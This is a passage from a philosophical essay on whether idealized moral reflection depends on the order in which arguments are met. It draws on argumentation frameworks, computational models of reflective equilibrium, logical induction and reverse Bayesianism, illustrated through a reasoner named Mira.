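Repetition matters less here than in majority merging. If Mira hears C in ten different wordings, D attacks all ten, and the result is the same as before. But the theory avoids counting arguments by ignoring their strength. An argument that makes B slightly less credible gets the same arrow as one that refutes it. Unlike the earlier model with credences, Dung's theory cannot represent an inconclusive debunking argument.

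### Arguments that attack each other

Richard Nixon was a Quaker, which suggests that he was a pacifist, and a Republican, which suggests that he was not. In Dung's version of this example, the two arguments attack each other. The grounded extension is empty because there is no unattacked argument to start from. There are two preferred extensions, each containing one of the arguments.

Singer's argument about strangers and the argument from close ties may be like this. If they attack each other, the cautious rule gives Mira no answer, while the preferred extensions correspond to the two Miras of the opening example. Atkinson and Bench-Capon's *Value-based Argumentation* describes dilemmas in general this way. The grounded extension includes neither side, and the preferred extensions permit either but offer no reason to choose.

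Mira still has to decide how much to give. If she kept what she already accepts whenever it remained part of a preferred extension, order would matter again, because she would keep whichever argument she had heard first. To avoid this, she needs to choose between the extensions for a reason that doesn't depend on her history.

A single mutual attack can also leave many other arguments undecided. Suppose Mira concludes that C attacks D, just as D attacks C. All four arguments are then attacked, so the grounded extension is empty, and the preferred extensions are {A, C} and {B, D}. A dispute about psychology experiments has therefore left her with no view about killing one to save five. Cayrol and colleagues prove that a new argument empties a grounded extension exactly when it attacks every previously unattacked argument and is itself attacked.

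A loop of three attacks is worse because it has no stable extension, and its only admissible set is the empty one. Dung imagines three people, each in love with the next. Any two could form a couple, but one of them would rather be with the third. If each possible couple counts as an argument, the three arguments attack one another in a loop. Dung doesn't regard the lack of a stable extension as a fault in the theory, since some situations have no stable solution.

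### Letting values decide which attacks succeed

In ethics and law, people can agree that one consideration counts against another and still disagree about which matters more. Bench-Capon's *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks* represents this by assigning each argument a value it promotes. An *audience* is a ranking of those values. An attack succeeds unless the audience ranks the attacked argument's value above the attacker's.

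Suppose A promotes saving lives and B promotes respect for persons. C and D are about facts. Bench-Capon ranks facts above every value for every audience, to rule out wishful thinking, so D still defeats C, and B stands. If Mira ranks respect above saving lives, she accepts B and D, as before. If she ranks saving lives higher, B's attack on A fails and she accepts A, B and D. She then grants that the killing uses someone as a means, but thinks that saving five lives matters more.

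A complete ranking also settles many cases that Dung's theory leaves open. Bench-Capon proves that such a ranking yields exactly one preferred extension if no loop of attacks consists entirely of arguments for the same value. Singer's argument survives and defeats the argument from close ties if Mira ranks the relief of suffering above loyalty, but loses to it if she ranks loyalty higher.

Some conclusions hold whatever the ranking. In a case Bench-Capon takes from legal theory, Hal, a diabetic, loses his insulin through no fault of his own. He enters the house of Carla, who is also diabetic and is out, and uses some of hers. Each of the following arguments attacks the one before it:

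- Hal was justified, because a person may use someone else's property to save a life. (Life)
- Taking the insulin infringed Carla's property rights. (Property)
- It did not infringe them if Hal compensates her. (Property)
- Hal need not compensate her, because nobody should die for being too poor to pay. (Life)

If we ignore values, this is the same chain as D → C → B → A, and Hal was not justified. Once we include them, he was justified whether life or property ranks higher. If life ranks higher, the appeal to Carla's property can't defeat his justification. If property ranks higher, the argument against compensation fails, and compensation resolves the complaint about her property. The ranking affects only whether he owes her anything. Bench-Capon calls an argument *objectively acceptable* if every audience accepts it. Mira can rely on such arguments before she has ranked her values.

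### Where the ranking comes from

For the remaining arguments, Mira has to supply a ranking of her values, which is a large part of what she hoped to learn by reflecting. Atkinson and Bench-Capon say that identifying the relevant values is generally part of formulating the problem. That may be reasonable for a court, whose legal system already has recognized purposes. In an idealization procedure, it would mean assuming part of the answer in advance.

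The philosopher John Searle made a similar complaint about theories of practical reasoning, arguing that people's ordered preferences are typically a product of such reasoning and so can't be its starting point. Bench-Capon, Doutre and Dunne (2007), in *Audiences in argumentation frameworks*, accept this and describe a dialogue that produces a ranking of values. A person begins with some arguments they want to keep, some they want to reject, and others they treat as optional. A critic attacks the arguments they want to keep. The person can answer by adopting an optional argument, ranking one value above another, or both. Each ranking binds them for the rest of the dialogue. They choose the least committing answer available, and a ranking alone counts as less committing than a new argument that also needs a ranking to succeed.

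This explains how someone could reach a ranking, but which ranking they reach can depend on the order of the attacks. Suppose Mira wants to keep an argument from loyalty that she should pay for her son's piano lessons, and an argument from need that she should donate monthly to a malaria charity. The critic attacks the first by arguing that strangers need the lesson money more, and the second by arguing that loyalty requires her to save the donation for her family. Mira could also answer either attack with an argument from fairness, but only by ranking fairness above the value that attack appeals to.

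If the critic attacks the lessons first, her least committing answer is to rank loyalty above need. She then can't defend the donation by ranking need above loyalty, so she uses an argument from fairness. If the critic attacks the donation first, she ranks need above loyalty and uses fairness to defend the lessons. In both cases she keeps the lessons and the donation, but she ends up with opposite rankings of loyalty and need, which will matter the next time loyalty and need conflict.

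The dialogue is also meant to find a ranking under which the person's initial favourites survive. This suits a politician who must keep tax rises out of a manifesto, which is one of the examples Bench-Capon and colleagues give. It suits reflection less well, since earlier inputs may already have shaped Mira's favourites.

In *Integrating Object and Meta-Level Value Based Argumentation*, Modgil and Bench-Capon instead let the ranking itself be argued about. In their example, the BBC forecasts a dry day in London and CNN forecasts rain. The claim that the BBC is more trustworthy attacks the arrow from the CNN forecast to the BBC forecast, so that attack fails. Someone can reply that statistics show CNN to be more accurate, and then argue that statistics are a better guide than instinct. Modgil and Bench-Capon prove that when such arguments form separate levels, the whole structure can be rewritten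 as an ordinary Dung framework without changing which of the original arguments are acceptable. Arguments about values can therefore be order-independent in the same way as arguments about actions.

But the arguments still have to support one ranking over the others. If Mira includes every possible ranking as an argument, each attacks all the others, and each has its own preferred extension. Five values give 120 rankings, and she again has to choose among them or accept only what they have in common.

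### Choosing the arguments and drawing the arrows

Dung's theory evaluates arguments that someone has already supplied. In a simple chain, each new argument at the end reverses the verdict on A. Mira accepts A if the chain has an odd number of arguments and rejects it if the number is even. Whoever decides when the debate ends can therefore decide whether Mira accepts A. Cayrol and colleagues say one use of their results is to help a debater choose which arguments to present.

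Considering all the arguments, as some idealization procedures require, doesn't let Mira avoid this problem if every argument has a reply. The chain of arguments then never ends, and the grounded extension is empty. There are two preferred extensions, one containing A and every second argument after it, and the other containing the rest.

Someone also has to decide which arguments attack which. Bench-Capon assumes that the people in a dispute agree about this. In Mira's case, a Kantian might object that B rests on a theory of what persons are owed, not on an intuition about trolleys, so C doesn't attack B. If Mira agrees and removes C's attack on B, then B defeats A whatever she thinks of D.

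Order could affect these decisions too. Mira might draw a single arrow from Singer's argument to the argument from close ties if she hears Singer first, and a single arrow the other way if she starts with close ties. She would then reach opposite conclusions from the same two arguments, even though she correctly computes the only extension of each diagram. The trolley experiments didn't measure which arguments people think attack which, so they don't show how often this happens. If people look harder for flaws in whatever conflicts with their present view, as Kelly suggests, they will probably find more attacks on the arguments they hear later.

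A fixed list of questions might help. Atkinson and Bench-Capon describe a standard form for arguments about what to do: in these circumstances, perform this action, to bring about a new situation, which achieves a goal and promotes a value. They list seventeen questions that can produce attacks on such an argument, such as whether the circumstances are as described, whether another action would achieve the same goal, and whether the action has a side effect that harms some other value. If Mira asks all seventeen about every argument, she is less likely to spare the ones she heard first from scrutiny. But her answers may still depend on what she has already come to believe.

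## Whether reflective equilibrium depends on the path taken

Dung's theory holds the arguments and attacks fixed while a person works out what to accept. Reflective equilibrium allows more to change, because Mira can revise both her principles and her judgments about cases until they agree.

In *Reflection without Equilibrium* (2004), Daniel Bonevac drew on belief revision theory to argue that the search for reflective equilibrium may never settle, and that where it settles may depend on the order of the steps. Both could happen with revision operators that always accept the latest sentence. Suppose Mira accepts the principle that one must never kill one person to save five, and so gives up her judgment that a bystander may divert the trolley. When she thinks about the trolley again, diverting it seems obviously right, so she returns to her judgment and drops the principle. If the principle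 and the judgment each seem compelling whenever she considers them, she will alternate for as long as she keeps reflecting, and if she stops, she will hold whichever she considered last.

McPherson raises a related objection in *The methodological irrelevance of reflective equilibrium*. When a principle and a judgment conflict, the method often allows more than one repair and doesn't specify which to make, so the outcome may be arbitrary. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls had already accepted that one person might have several equilibria (as Wei Dai later did) and that the "course of reflection itself" might affect which principles they settle on, but he set the question aside.

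### A model of mutual adjustment

These objections are hard to assess while "adjustment" and "fit" remain vague. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equlibrium Precise*, replace them with a model that a computer can run. It starts from a fixed list of sentences and a fixed set of valid arguments connecting them. A person's *commitments* are the sentences they accept, and their *theory* is a consistent set of sentences that serve as principles. The model scores each combination of commitments and theory on three aims:

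- **Account:** the theory should imply the person's commitments and nothing else.
- **Systematicity:** a few principles should imply a lot.
- **Faithfulness:** the person should keep the commitments they started with.

For account, each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply costs 1 point. Each sentence that the theory implies, but on which the person has no view, costs 0.3. With *N* as the number of sentences, counting a sentence and its negation once, the formulas are:

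account = 1 − (penalty points / *N*)²

systematicity = 1 − ((number of principles − 1) / number of sentences the theory implies)²

faithfulness = 1 − (number of initial commitments dropped or reversed / *N*)²

The total score is a weighted average of the three. The person first picks the theory that scores best given their commitments, then the commitments that score best given that theory, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. If several options tie, the person keeps the current one if it is among them and otherwise chooses at random.

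Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, gives an example with four sentences:

- **Judge:** A judge must not have an innocent person executed to stop rioters from killing five hostages.
- **Switch:** A bystander may divert the trolley so that one person dies instead of five.
- **Push:** A bystander must not push a man in front of the trolley to save five.
- **Principle:** A person must let five die if saving them requires killing someone else.

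The last sentence implies Judge and Push and contradicts Switch. Suppose Mira begins with the three judgments and no view about the principle. Freivogel's weights are 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness. The table compares two theories she could adopt in the first step.

| Theory | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The principle alone | 0.894 | 1 | 1 | 0.942 |
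| Judge, Switch and Push as three separate principles | 0.994 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.909 |

Mira chooses the principle because it is simpler, although it fits her judgments less well. In the second step, keeping her judgment about Switch despite the principle would score 0.966. Reversing that judgment and accepting everything the principle implies scores 0.994, so she does that. Nothing changes after this, and the run ends.

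### Settling, and getting stuck

Beisbart and colleagues prove that every run ends. Mira changes her theory or commitments only when this raises her score, so she can never return to a combination she has left, and there are only finitely many combinations. This answers the first half of Bonevac's objection for someone with a fixed list of sentences and fixed arguments and weights. The proof does not guarantee that reflection will end for someone who keeps meeting new arguments, because each new argument can change the scores.

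The second half, about the order of the steps, holds even in this small example. Freivogel also tried weights of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. With these, the three separate principles beat the general principle in the first step by 0.946 to 0.926. Mira keeps all her judgments, rejects the general principle, and stops with a score of 0.95. She would score 0.994 if she accepted the general principle and gave up Switch, but she would have to change her theory and her commitments at the same time, which the rules don't allow.

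If she begins with the general principle as her theory and adjusts her judgments first, she gives up Switch and reaches 0.994. The same judgments, sentences and weights therefore lead to different results depending on whether she adjusts her theory or her judgments first. The model always adjusts the theory first, so this difference does not appear in it.

The example also shows that a procedure for finding the best combination can miss it. The highest-scoring combination depends only on Mira's starting commitments, the arguments and the weights. If reflection aims at that combination, getting stuck at 0.95 is a failure of search that a reasoner who could compare every combination would avoid. Beisbart and colleagues mostly take this view, but they mention the alternative that following the right steps is what justifies a result. On that alternative, both of Mira's results may be justified.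 Idealizing views of value must likewise specify either a procedure or a standard that the result must meet.

### How often the simulations give one answer

Freivogel ran the model on 13,000 randomly generated sets of arguments, each connecting seven sentences. He paired each set with two random sets of starting commitments, which gave 26,000 set-ups. He counted only *full equilibria*, which have the highest possible score and in which the commitments are exactly what the theory implies. At least one full equilibrium was reached in 13,621 set-ups, and exactly one in 10,440 of those (77%). For 2,444 sets of arguments, each of the two starting points led to exactly one full equilibrium, and in 648 of these cases (27%) both led to the same one.

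A single starting point can lead to several full equilibria only when theories tie and the choice between them is random. In an example from Beisbart and colleagues, someone starts with five judgments and could adopt either of two incompatible principles. Each principle implies three of the judgments and contradicts one of the others. Because the situation is symmetrical, two theories tie in the first step, and the choice between them determines which principle the person ends up with.

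Even when people with different starting points don't reach the same view, reflection tends to bring them closer. Only 7% of pairs could combine their starting commitments without contradiction, compared with 31% at the end. Freivogel also tried all 2,186 possible sets of starting commitments on each of 30 sets of arguments. Typically, about 870 of them reached a full equilibrium, but there were only 22 different ones. He attributes this narrowing to systematicity, which rules out most theories. The results for different weights support him:

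| Weights for account, systematicity and faithfulness | Starting points with exactly one full equilibrium | Pairs that agree | Typical number of different equilibria |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.35, 0.55, 0.10 | 83% | 34% | 16 |
| 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 | 77% | 27% | 22 |
| 0.46, 0.10, 0.44 | 78% | 15% | 55 |

The first column of percentages is the most relevant to order, and it is fairly reassuring. But it leaves out the 12,379 set-ups that never reached a full equilibrium, including any that got stuck as Mira did. Freivogel argues that critics can't hold such results against the method, because the results can still be improved. That reply is fair if the question is whether two fully justified views can conflict. It is less comforting to someone who is stuck, since no single step would improve their score and they may never notice the better view.

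Seven sentences is also very few. Freivogel mentions a real application of the method that used more than a hundred sentences, which would allow over 10⁴⁷ sets of commitments and many more chances for ties.

### Cases that arrive one at a time

These simulations don't test what happens when arguments or cases arrive in different orders. As Freivogel points out, the model compares whole theories and whole sets of commitments at each step, so it never makes a series of small changes whose order could matter. Every argument is also available from the start.

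The trolley example shows what can happen otherwise. Suppose Mira uses the weights 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, but considers one case at a time and reaches equilibrium before moving to the next. Each time, she treats her current views as her starting commitments and adds the new judgment, replacing any view that directly contradicts it.

| Position of Switch | Mira's final view of Switch | Her final view of the general principle |
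| --- | --- | --- |
| First or second | Accepts it | Rejects it |
| Last | Rejects it | Accepts it |

When Switch comes last, Mira has already adopted the general principle to explain Judge and Push. The principle is then one of her commitments, so any theory that rejects it scores lower on account. When Switch comes earlier, it rules out the principle before she has a reason to adopt it. This order effect runs in the same direction as the one in the trolley experiments, where people judged Switch more harshly after Push. It also makes precise Gloor's suggestion that principles adopted early gain an advantage over later rivals.

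Mira could remove this effect by keeping a list of her original judgments and starting again from the whole list whenever she adds one. Apart from ties, the order would then not matter, for the same reason that it doesn't matter when someone merges a whole list of inputs. But this works only if the judgments on the list don't themselves depend on order, and the experiments suggest that some do.

Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, built a model in which cases arrive one at a time. Each case is a string of yes-or-no features. A principle consists of a central case and a tolerance, which is the number of features in which another case can differ from the central one and still be covered. When an intuition conflicts with the principle, the person can move the central case, change the tolerance, suppress the intuition or postpone the case. They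 never reopen a case after accepting or rejecting it.

Suppose Mira's principle is about when she must help someone, and its central case is a child in a pond. The child is nearby, helping is cheap, nobody else can help, and the child isn't a relative. Her principle covers any case that differs in at most one of these four features, and she responds to conflicts by moving the central case if she can. She has a strong intuition that she must help in each of two further cases:

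- **Crowd:** The child in the pond is a stranger, but other people could help.
- **Cousin:** A cousin abroad needs cheap help that only she can give.

Mira ends up accommodating whichever case she considers first. Crowd differs from the pond in one feature and Cousin differs from it in two, but Crowd and Cousin differ from each other in three, so no central case is within one feature of both. If she considers Crowd first, she accepts it, then can't fit Cousin and eventually suppresses her intuition about Cousin. If she considers Cousin first, she moves her central case to include it, and Crowd no longer fits.

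In Baumgaertner and Lassiter's simulations, each group had ten people and each case had five features. When people started with different principles, they reached close to ten different equilibria. Starting with the same principle reduced this divergence, but people could still diverge even with the same intuitions and the same order of cases, because they sometimes resolved conflicts differently. More intuitions led to more divergence, since each one was another possible source of conflict. Seeing the cases in different orders magnified the divergence, although sharing a starting principle did more to produce similar principles than sharing an order.

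The ban on reopening cases probably makes order matter more than it would for a real person. Baumgaertner and Lassiter chose it to guarantee that each individual reaches equilibrium. A person who could go back to Crowd after considering Cousin might find a principle that covers both, for example by increasing the tolerance, but might also keep changing their mind. Together, the two models suggest that comparing everything at once removes most of the influence of order but quickly becomes unmanageable, while working case by case is feasible but gives early cases more influence.

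Other models fall in between. Brun, Betz and Beisbart (2025) describe one by Richard Lohse in which people can't consider every possible theory and have to proceed piecemeal. Lohse used it to study when citizens with different moral outlooks would agree on a conception of justice, not to compare orders.

In *Modelling Reflective Equilibrium with Belief Revision Theory*, Freivogel (2021) returns to the theory behind Bonevac's objection. He starts from *semi-revision*, in which a person adds a new sentence and then restores consistency by giving up some sentences, possibly including the new one. He adds a way to compare the stability of different states and shows that the resulting operations satisfy postulates of rational belief change. Belief revision theory therefore doesn't require Mira to accept whatever she considered last. But the order in which she considers things may still matter,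 as it does with the improvement operators.

### Whether several endpoints are acceptable

Freivogel concludes from his simulations that defenders of reflective equilibrium should be pluralists and accept that several conflicting views can be fully justified. T. M. Scanlon defends a similar position. When two people reach different equilibria, he recommends finding where their reflections diverged and asking who made the better decision at that point. If neither did, he accepts that both views are justified. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds that judging two views equally justified is no less objective than judging one to be better.

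This pluralist reply is good when theories tie. If two theories do equally well by every standard Mira accepts, she makes no mistake by choosing either, just as with two equally good jobs. The reply is much weaker when she is stuck at 0.95 and could have reached 0.994, because her own standards rank the second result higher.

Scanlon's test is also limited when the order of reflection causes the disagreement, because each person judges the point where they diverged using views she formed after it. The Mira who adopted the general principle before considering Switch will think the other Mira went wrong by accepting Switch. The other Mira will think the principle was a hasty generalization from two cases. They might still make progress by comparing their reasoning, and Freivogel suggests that discovering such a disagreement should prompt both to reconsider.

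Communication can increase agreement. Brun and colleagues describe a later model by Baumgaertner and Lassiter in which people tell others how they classified each case, and those classifications serve as precedents. In this model, groups with more connections were more likely to converge on one principle. But this agreement could still depend on order, since whoever classifies a case first sets the precedent.

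Even where pluralism is right about justification, Mira may need a single answer about what to do. One option is to act only on what all her equilibria share. In the example with five judgments and two rival principles, the two equilibria share only one of the five judgments. Equilibria reached by different people may have nothing in common. For each of the 30 sets of arguments that Freivogel tested with every possible starting point, every sentence appeared in some full equilibrium and its negation in another, so no sentence belonged to all of them.

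## Learning the consequences of what one already believes

In the simulations of reflective equilibrium, every valid argument is available from the start. Real people find arguments one at a time. Many moral arguments contain no new facts but show what follows from claims the listener already accepts. Before Mira heard Singer's argument, she knew that donations save children's lives, and she thought that people must save a life when they can do so with little sacrifice. She hadn't noticed that these beliefs seem to imply that she must give up luxuries.

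Standard probability theory doesn't allow for this kind of learning. One of its rules is that if *A* implies *B*, a person's credence in *B* must be at least as high as in *A*. If Singer's premises imply his conclusion and Mira has a credence of 0.8 in the premises, she should already have a credence of at least 0.8 in the conclusion, so she should learn nothing from the argument. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives a starker example. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, this follows from arithmetic, so the rule requires everyone to be as sure of it as they are that 1 + 1 = 2. Only a *logically omniscient* reasoner, who knows every consequence of every belief, could follow this rule.

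### Making room for logical learning

The statistician I. J. Good recognized the problem in 1950 and proposed a weaker standard of coherence for limited reasoners. In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking suggested that people need to obey the rule about implication only once they have proved the implication. This is sensible, but it leaves open what credences they should have before the proof.

In 1983, Daniel Garber instead treated "*A* implies *B*" as one more sentence that a person can be unsure of and then learn. He wanted to explain how old evidence can support a new theory. Astronomers had long known about an oddity in Mercury's orbit, for example, but they could still learn that Einstein's general theory of relativity implied it. Ellery Eells later found flaws in both Hacking's and Garber's proposals.

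Suppose Mira has a credence of 0.8 in the principle that people must save lives when doing so takes little sacrifice, 0.25 in the claim that she must give away much of her income, and 0.2 in the claim that she must sometimes put strangers before her own children. At first she sees no connection between the three. She then learns two valid arguments, one showing that the principle implies the claim about her income, and the other that the claim about her income implies the claim about her children. In the simplest model, she responds to each argument only by removing the possibilities it rules out.

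| Arguments Mira has heard | Credence in the principle | Credence that she must give away much of her income |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Only the first | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Only the second | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| Both, in either order | 0.20 | 0.25 |

The first argument rules out the possibilities in which the principle is true but she needn't give away much. She had assigned those possibilities 60 of her 100 points. Ruling them out raises her credence in the conclusion but lowers her credence in the principle, since she now sees that the principle has a consequence she finds unlikely.

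As with the findings about fish, her final credences don't depend on the order of the arguments. But she may have to act before she has heard both. If she decides how much to give after hearing only one, she will think a large gift is either probably required or almost certainly not required, depending on which argument came first. She also can't tell when she has heard everything relevant, because her beliefs have infinitely many consequences.

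### Pushing credences up and down with true theorems

An endless supply of consequences creates a further problem. In *All Mathematicians are Trollable*, Abram Demski proves that someone who chooses which theorems to reveal, and when, can manipulate certain reasoners without ever telling them anything false. He calls such reasoners "trollable". The simplest version of the result, which Demski credits mainly to Scott Garrabrant, applies to any reasoner that meets four conditions:

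- It has credences in the sentences of arithmetic, and a computer could calculate them.
- Its credences respect the logic of "and", "or" and "not".
- It gives no theorem of Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, a credence of 0.
- It conditions on each theorem it learns.

Take any sentence *x* in which this reasoner's credence is strictly between 0 and 1. The manipulator first looks for a theorem *t* that the reasoner would consider no more than 50% likely if *x* were true. The manipulator then reveals only that *x* implies *t*, which is a theorem because *t* is. This removes the cases in which *x* is true and *t* is false, at least half of the cases in which *x* is true. It removes none of the cases in which *x* is false, so the odds of *x* fall by at least half:

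P(*x* and *t*) / P(not-*x*) ≤ ½ × P(*x*) / P(not-*x*)

The manipulator can push the credence in *x* as low as they like by repeating this with new theorems. They can then raise the credence in *x* again by doing the same to not-*x*.

A suitable *t* always exists because no computer program can output "yes" for every provable sentence of arithmetic, output "no" for every disprovable one, and always finish. Suppose the reasoner, assuming *x*, gave every theorem a credence above one half and every disprovable sentence a credence of at most one half. Comparing each credence with one half would then give such a program. So the reasoner must give some theorem a credence of at most one half, or some disprovable sentence a credence above one half. In the second case, the negation of that sentence is a theorem with a credence below one half.

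In Demski's own version, the reasoner conditions on "*t* is provable" instead of on *t*. Its credences must obey a logic of provability called GLS, which includes the principle that whatever is provable is true. The manipulator can lower the reasoner's credence in *x* if its credence that *x* can't be disproved is strictly between 0 and 1, and can raise it if its credence that *x* is provable is strictly between 0 and 1. By adding theorems to any sequence the reasoner is working through, the manipulator can make the reasoner's credences in some sentences swing forever, coming arbitrarily close to both 0 and 1. In *Questioning GLS-Coherence*, Demski later called the choice of GLS as a model of limited reasoning "highly questionable", but the simpler version doesn't use GLS.

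Conditioning is still order-independent for any finite list of theorems, but that doesn't guarantee that an infinite list leads to the same beliefs in every order. Similarly, any finite collection of terms from the series 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + … has the same sum in any order, but rearranging the whole series can make it converge to any real number.

The theorem relies on the richness of arithmetic, so it doesn't apply directly to a short list of moral claims. Each informative proof removes at least one row from Mira's table, so if the table has finitely many rows, her credences must eventually stop moving. They can still swing widely before then, as her two arguments show. An adversary can likewise make Demski's reasoner badly wrong about sentences that it will later prove or refute.

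Demski worries less about outside manipulators than about reasoners who mislead themselves through their choice of what to prove next. Someone who looks only for awkward implications of views they dislike will find many. One suggested remedy is to consider how the proofs were selected, just as someone judging the colours in a ball pit should ask whether the balls they have seen were drawn at random. But in *You Can't Beat a Troll by Predicting It*, Demski sketches an argument that manipulation is fairly easy, even for someone who can't find theorems that halve the odds.

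### A prior that resists manipulation

Sam Eisenstat found a set of starting credences, or *prior*, that avoids the endless swings. Demski presents it in *An Untrollable Mathematician* (2018). The construction is simple:

1. Give every sentence *S* a positive weight *μ*(*S*), with the weights adding up to 1.
2. Imagine that nature announces true sentences one at a time, drawing each at random according to these weights and skipping any that contradict the earlier ones by the logic of "and", "or" and "not".
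3. Let the credence in a sentence be the probability that it appears somewhere in this endless list.

When the reasoner learns its fifth sentence, it conditions on "the fifth sentence announced is *S*", not just on *S*. This is how it escapes Demski's theorem. However many awkward implications of *x* it has learned, nature might announce *x* itself next, and the chance of this is never lower than the weight of *x*. So as long as the announcements haven't settled *S*,

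*μ*(*S*) ≤ credence in *S* ≤ 1 − *μ*(not-*S*)

If *S* has a weight of 0.02 and its negation has a weight of 0.03, nobody can push the credence in *S* below 0.02 or above 0.97 without settling the question.

The credences also converge, even for sentences that no announcement ever settles, and the limit depends only on which sentences are eventually announced, not on their order. This is because the credence in *S* depends almost entirely on a large finite collection of sentences. Once the reasoner has learned all the logical connections it will ever learn within that collection, later theorems can hardly affect *S*. Order also makes no difference after a finite list, because future draws only have to be consistent with everything announced so far. This order-independence is stronger than what strict conditioning alone provides, since it covers endless sequences.

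The protection is weak for most sentences, as a commenter on *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* objected. Since the weights add up to 1, at most 100 sentences can have a weight of 0.01 or more. The guarantee allows the probability of each of the others to swing from below 1% to above 99% before it settles. A reasoner with this prior also never learns that someone is choosing the announcements, and after a thousand selected theorems still expects the next one to be a random draw.

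In moral reflection, the weights would determine how far argument could lower one's credence in each claim. If Mira gave "close ties are reasons in their own right" a weight of 0.2, no series of awkward implications could push her credence in it below 0.2 without refuting it. She would need a reason to protect that claim more than its rivals, and the theorem doesn't supply one.

### Credences as market prices

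*Logical Induction* drops the requirement that reasoners condition on each theorem. It treats credences as prices in a market. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true, so a price of 75 cents represents a credence of 0.75. A slow process publishes theorems day by day, while traders try to profit from patterns in the prices.

The prices form a *logical inductor* if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Suppose the market always priced "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents. A trader could buy a share every day and, once the proof appeared, gain 50 cents on each, so these prices would not form a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues show how to compute prices that do, for any computable process that publishes the theorems.

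This means that the price of every sentence approaches a limit. If a price kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. The limiting prices obey the laws of probability. They are 1 for every theorem, 0 for every disprovable sentence, and strictly between 0 and 1 for sentences that the axioms neither prove nor disprove (*undecidable* sentences).

A logical inductor also learns patterns before it can check individual cases. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists. For large enough *n*, the market will give a high price to "the output for input *n* is 0, 1 or 2" by day *n*, perhaps long before anyone can finish running the program on that input. Mira might similarly come to trust a friend whose surprising moral conclusions have always turned out to follow from her own principles.

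None of these guarantees applies to any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that someone could set every price to 0 on day 23, and the sequence would still count as a logical inductor. There is also no general way to compute how long the prices will take to settle.

*The Set of Logical Inductors is Not Convex* shows how far two inductors can disagree before they converge. It uses sentences of the form "on day *n*, the first inductor prices this sentence below 50 cents". The first inductor can't predict its own prices that precisely, so it prices these sentences near 50 cents. A second inductor, with more powerful traders, prices them close to $1 when they are true and close to $0 when they are false. Both inductors use the same axioms and meet the same criterion.

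The order of the proofs makes no difference in the limit for sentences that the axioms settle, since their prices go to 1 or 0 regardless. But the criterion doesn't guarantee order-independence for undecidable sentences, because inductors for the same axioms can have very different limiting prices for the same undecidable sentence. A method could check which of two theorems appears first and build a different inductor depending on the answer. It would satisfy the criterion either way, but its limiting price would depend on the order.

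Order could probably matter even without such a contrived design. A trader who buys a theorem cheaply before its proof appears makes a profit, and can spend the money on an undecidable sentence. If the proof had come first, the trader would have had less to spend. No later theorem settles the undecidable sentence, so the effect on its price may persist. Eisenstat's prior does better in this respect, but it can't learn patterns early as the logical inductor can.

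### Possibilities nobody had considered

An argument can also introduce a possibility that the reader never thought of. Suppose Mira has a credence of 0.6 in the impartial view and 0.4 in the partial view. She then reads about a third view, on which she owes only what would be enough if everyone else did their share. Her table has no row for this view, so she can't condition on it.

The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed *reverse Bayesianism*, a rule under which the ratios between a person's credences in the old possibilities should stay the same when she becomes aware of a new one. If Mira gives the third view a credence of 0.5, her credences in the other two fall to 0.3 and 0.2, which keeps their ratio at 3 to 2.

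The rule doesn't determine how much credence a new view should get, and that choice can make order matter. Suppose Mira always gives a new view half of her total credence. If she meets two new views, one after the other, the first ends up with 0.25 and the second with 0.5. She could instead decide that each new view should get as much credence as her original two views together. The two new views and the original pair would then have a third each, in either order. This resembles the choice between setting a credence and setting a Bayes factor, because in each case only the second method describes an input without referring to what came before it.

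Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson reject reverse Bayesianism as a general rule. In one of their examples, you see your partner enter your best friend's house after claiming to be working late, and you conclude that the two are having an affair. Another friend then suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for you. The suggestion should make an affair less likely relative to an innocent friendship, even though you had already considered both.

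Their example also shows how the rule can make order matter. The visit would never have convinced you of an affair if you had thought of a party beforehand, but if you think of the party only afterwards and keep your current ratios, you will remain convinced. To get the same answer in both cases, you have to add the new possibility to your original credences and then reconsider what you saw. Mira would have to do the same with a debunking argument she hadn't foreseen.

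Anna Mahtani raises a different difficulty. You hear someone singing in the shower of a flat, and think it equally likely to be Bob, who is a tenant, or his landlord. Then you realize there may be another tenant. Reverse Bayesianism requires you to keep "Bob" and "the landlord" equally likely. But you also considered "a tenant" and "the landlord" equally likely, and if you keep that ratio too, you have no credence left for the other tenant. So you have to decide which of your old claims the rule applies to.

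Joe Roussos separates extending one's credences to a new possibility from revising one's old credences because of it. This distinction helps show where order has its effects. Mira has to decide how much credence to give the new possibility. To revise her old credences, she also has to decide whether to go back to all her earlier evidence or only adjust the conclusions she drew from it.

### Which effects further thought removes

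Suppose two copies of Mira hear the same arguments in different orders and disagree halfway through. If they disagree only because each has yet to hear some of the arguments the other has heard, and both reason by striking out rows, they will agree once they have heard them all. They can also resolve a disagreement about a late idea if they remember their earlier evidence and reconsider it. Both disagreements result from limited time and memory, and an idealization procedure could provide more of each.

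More thinking may not help if the copies gave newcomers different amounts of credence, or if a question is undecidable given everything they accept. In the second case, no proof can settle the question, and their credences may approach different limits even if both copies meet the standards of logical induction. Some moral questions may be like this. If Mira's principles and judgments imply nothing about how to weigh her children against strangers, she won't find an answer by studying their consequences, however long she spends.

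If the two copies still disagree after a thousand arguments, they may be unable to tell whether the next argument would settle the question or no further argument would. Someone who simulated both copies and found this disagreement would learn that the copies' views had depended on order so far, but not whether that would last.

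## Experiences that change what a person values

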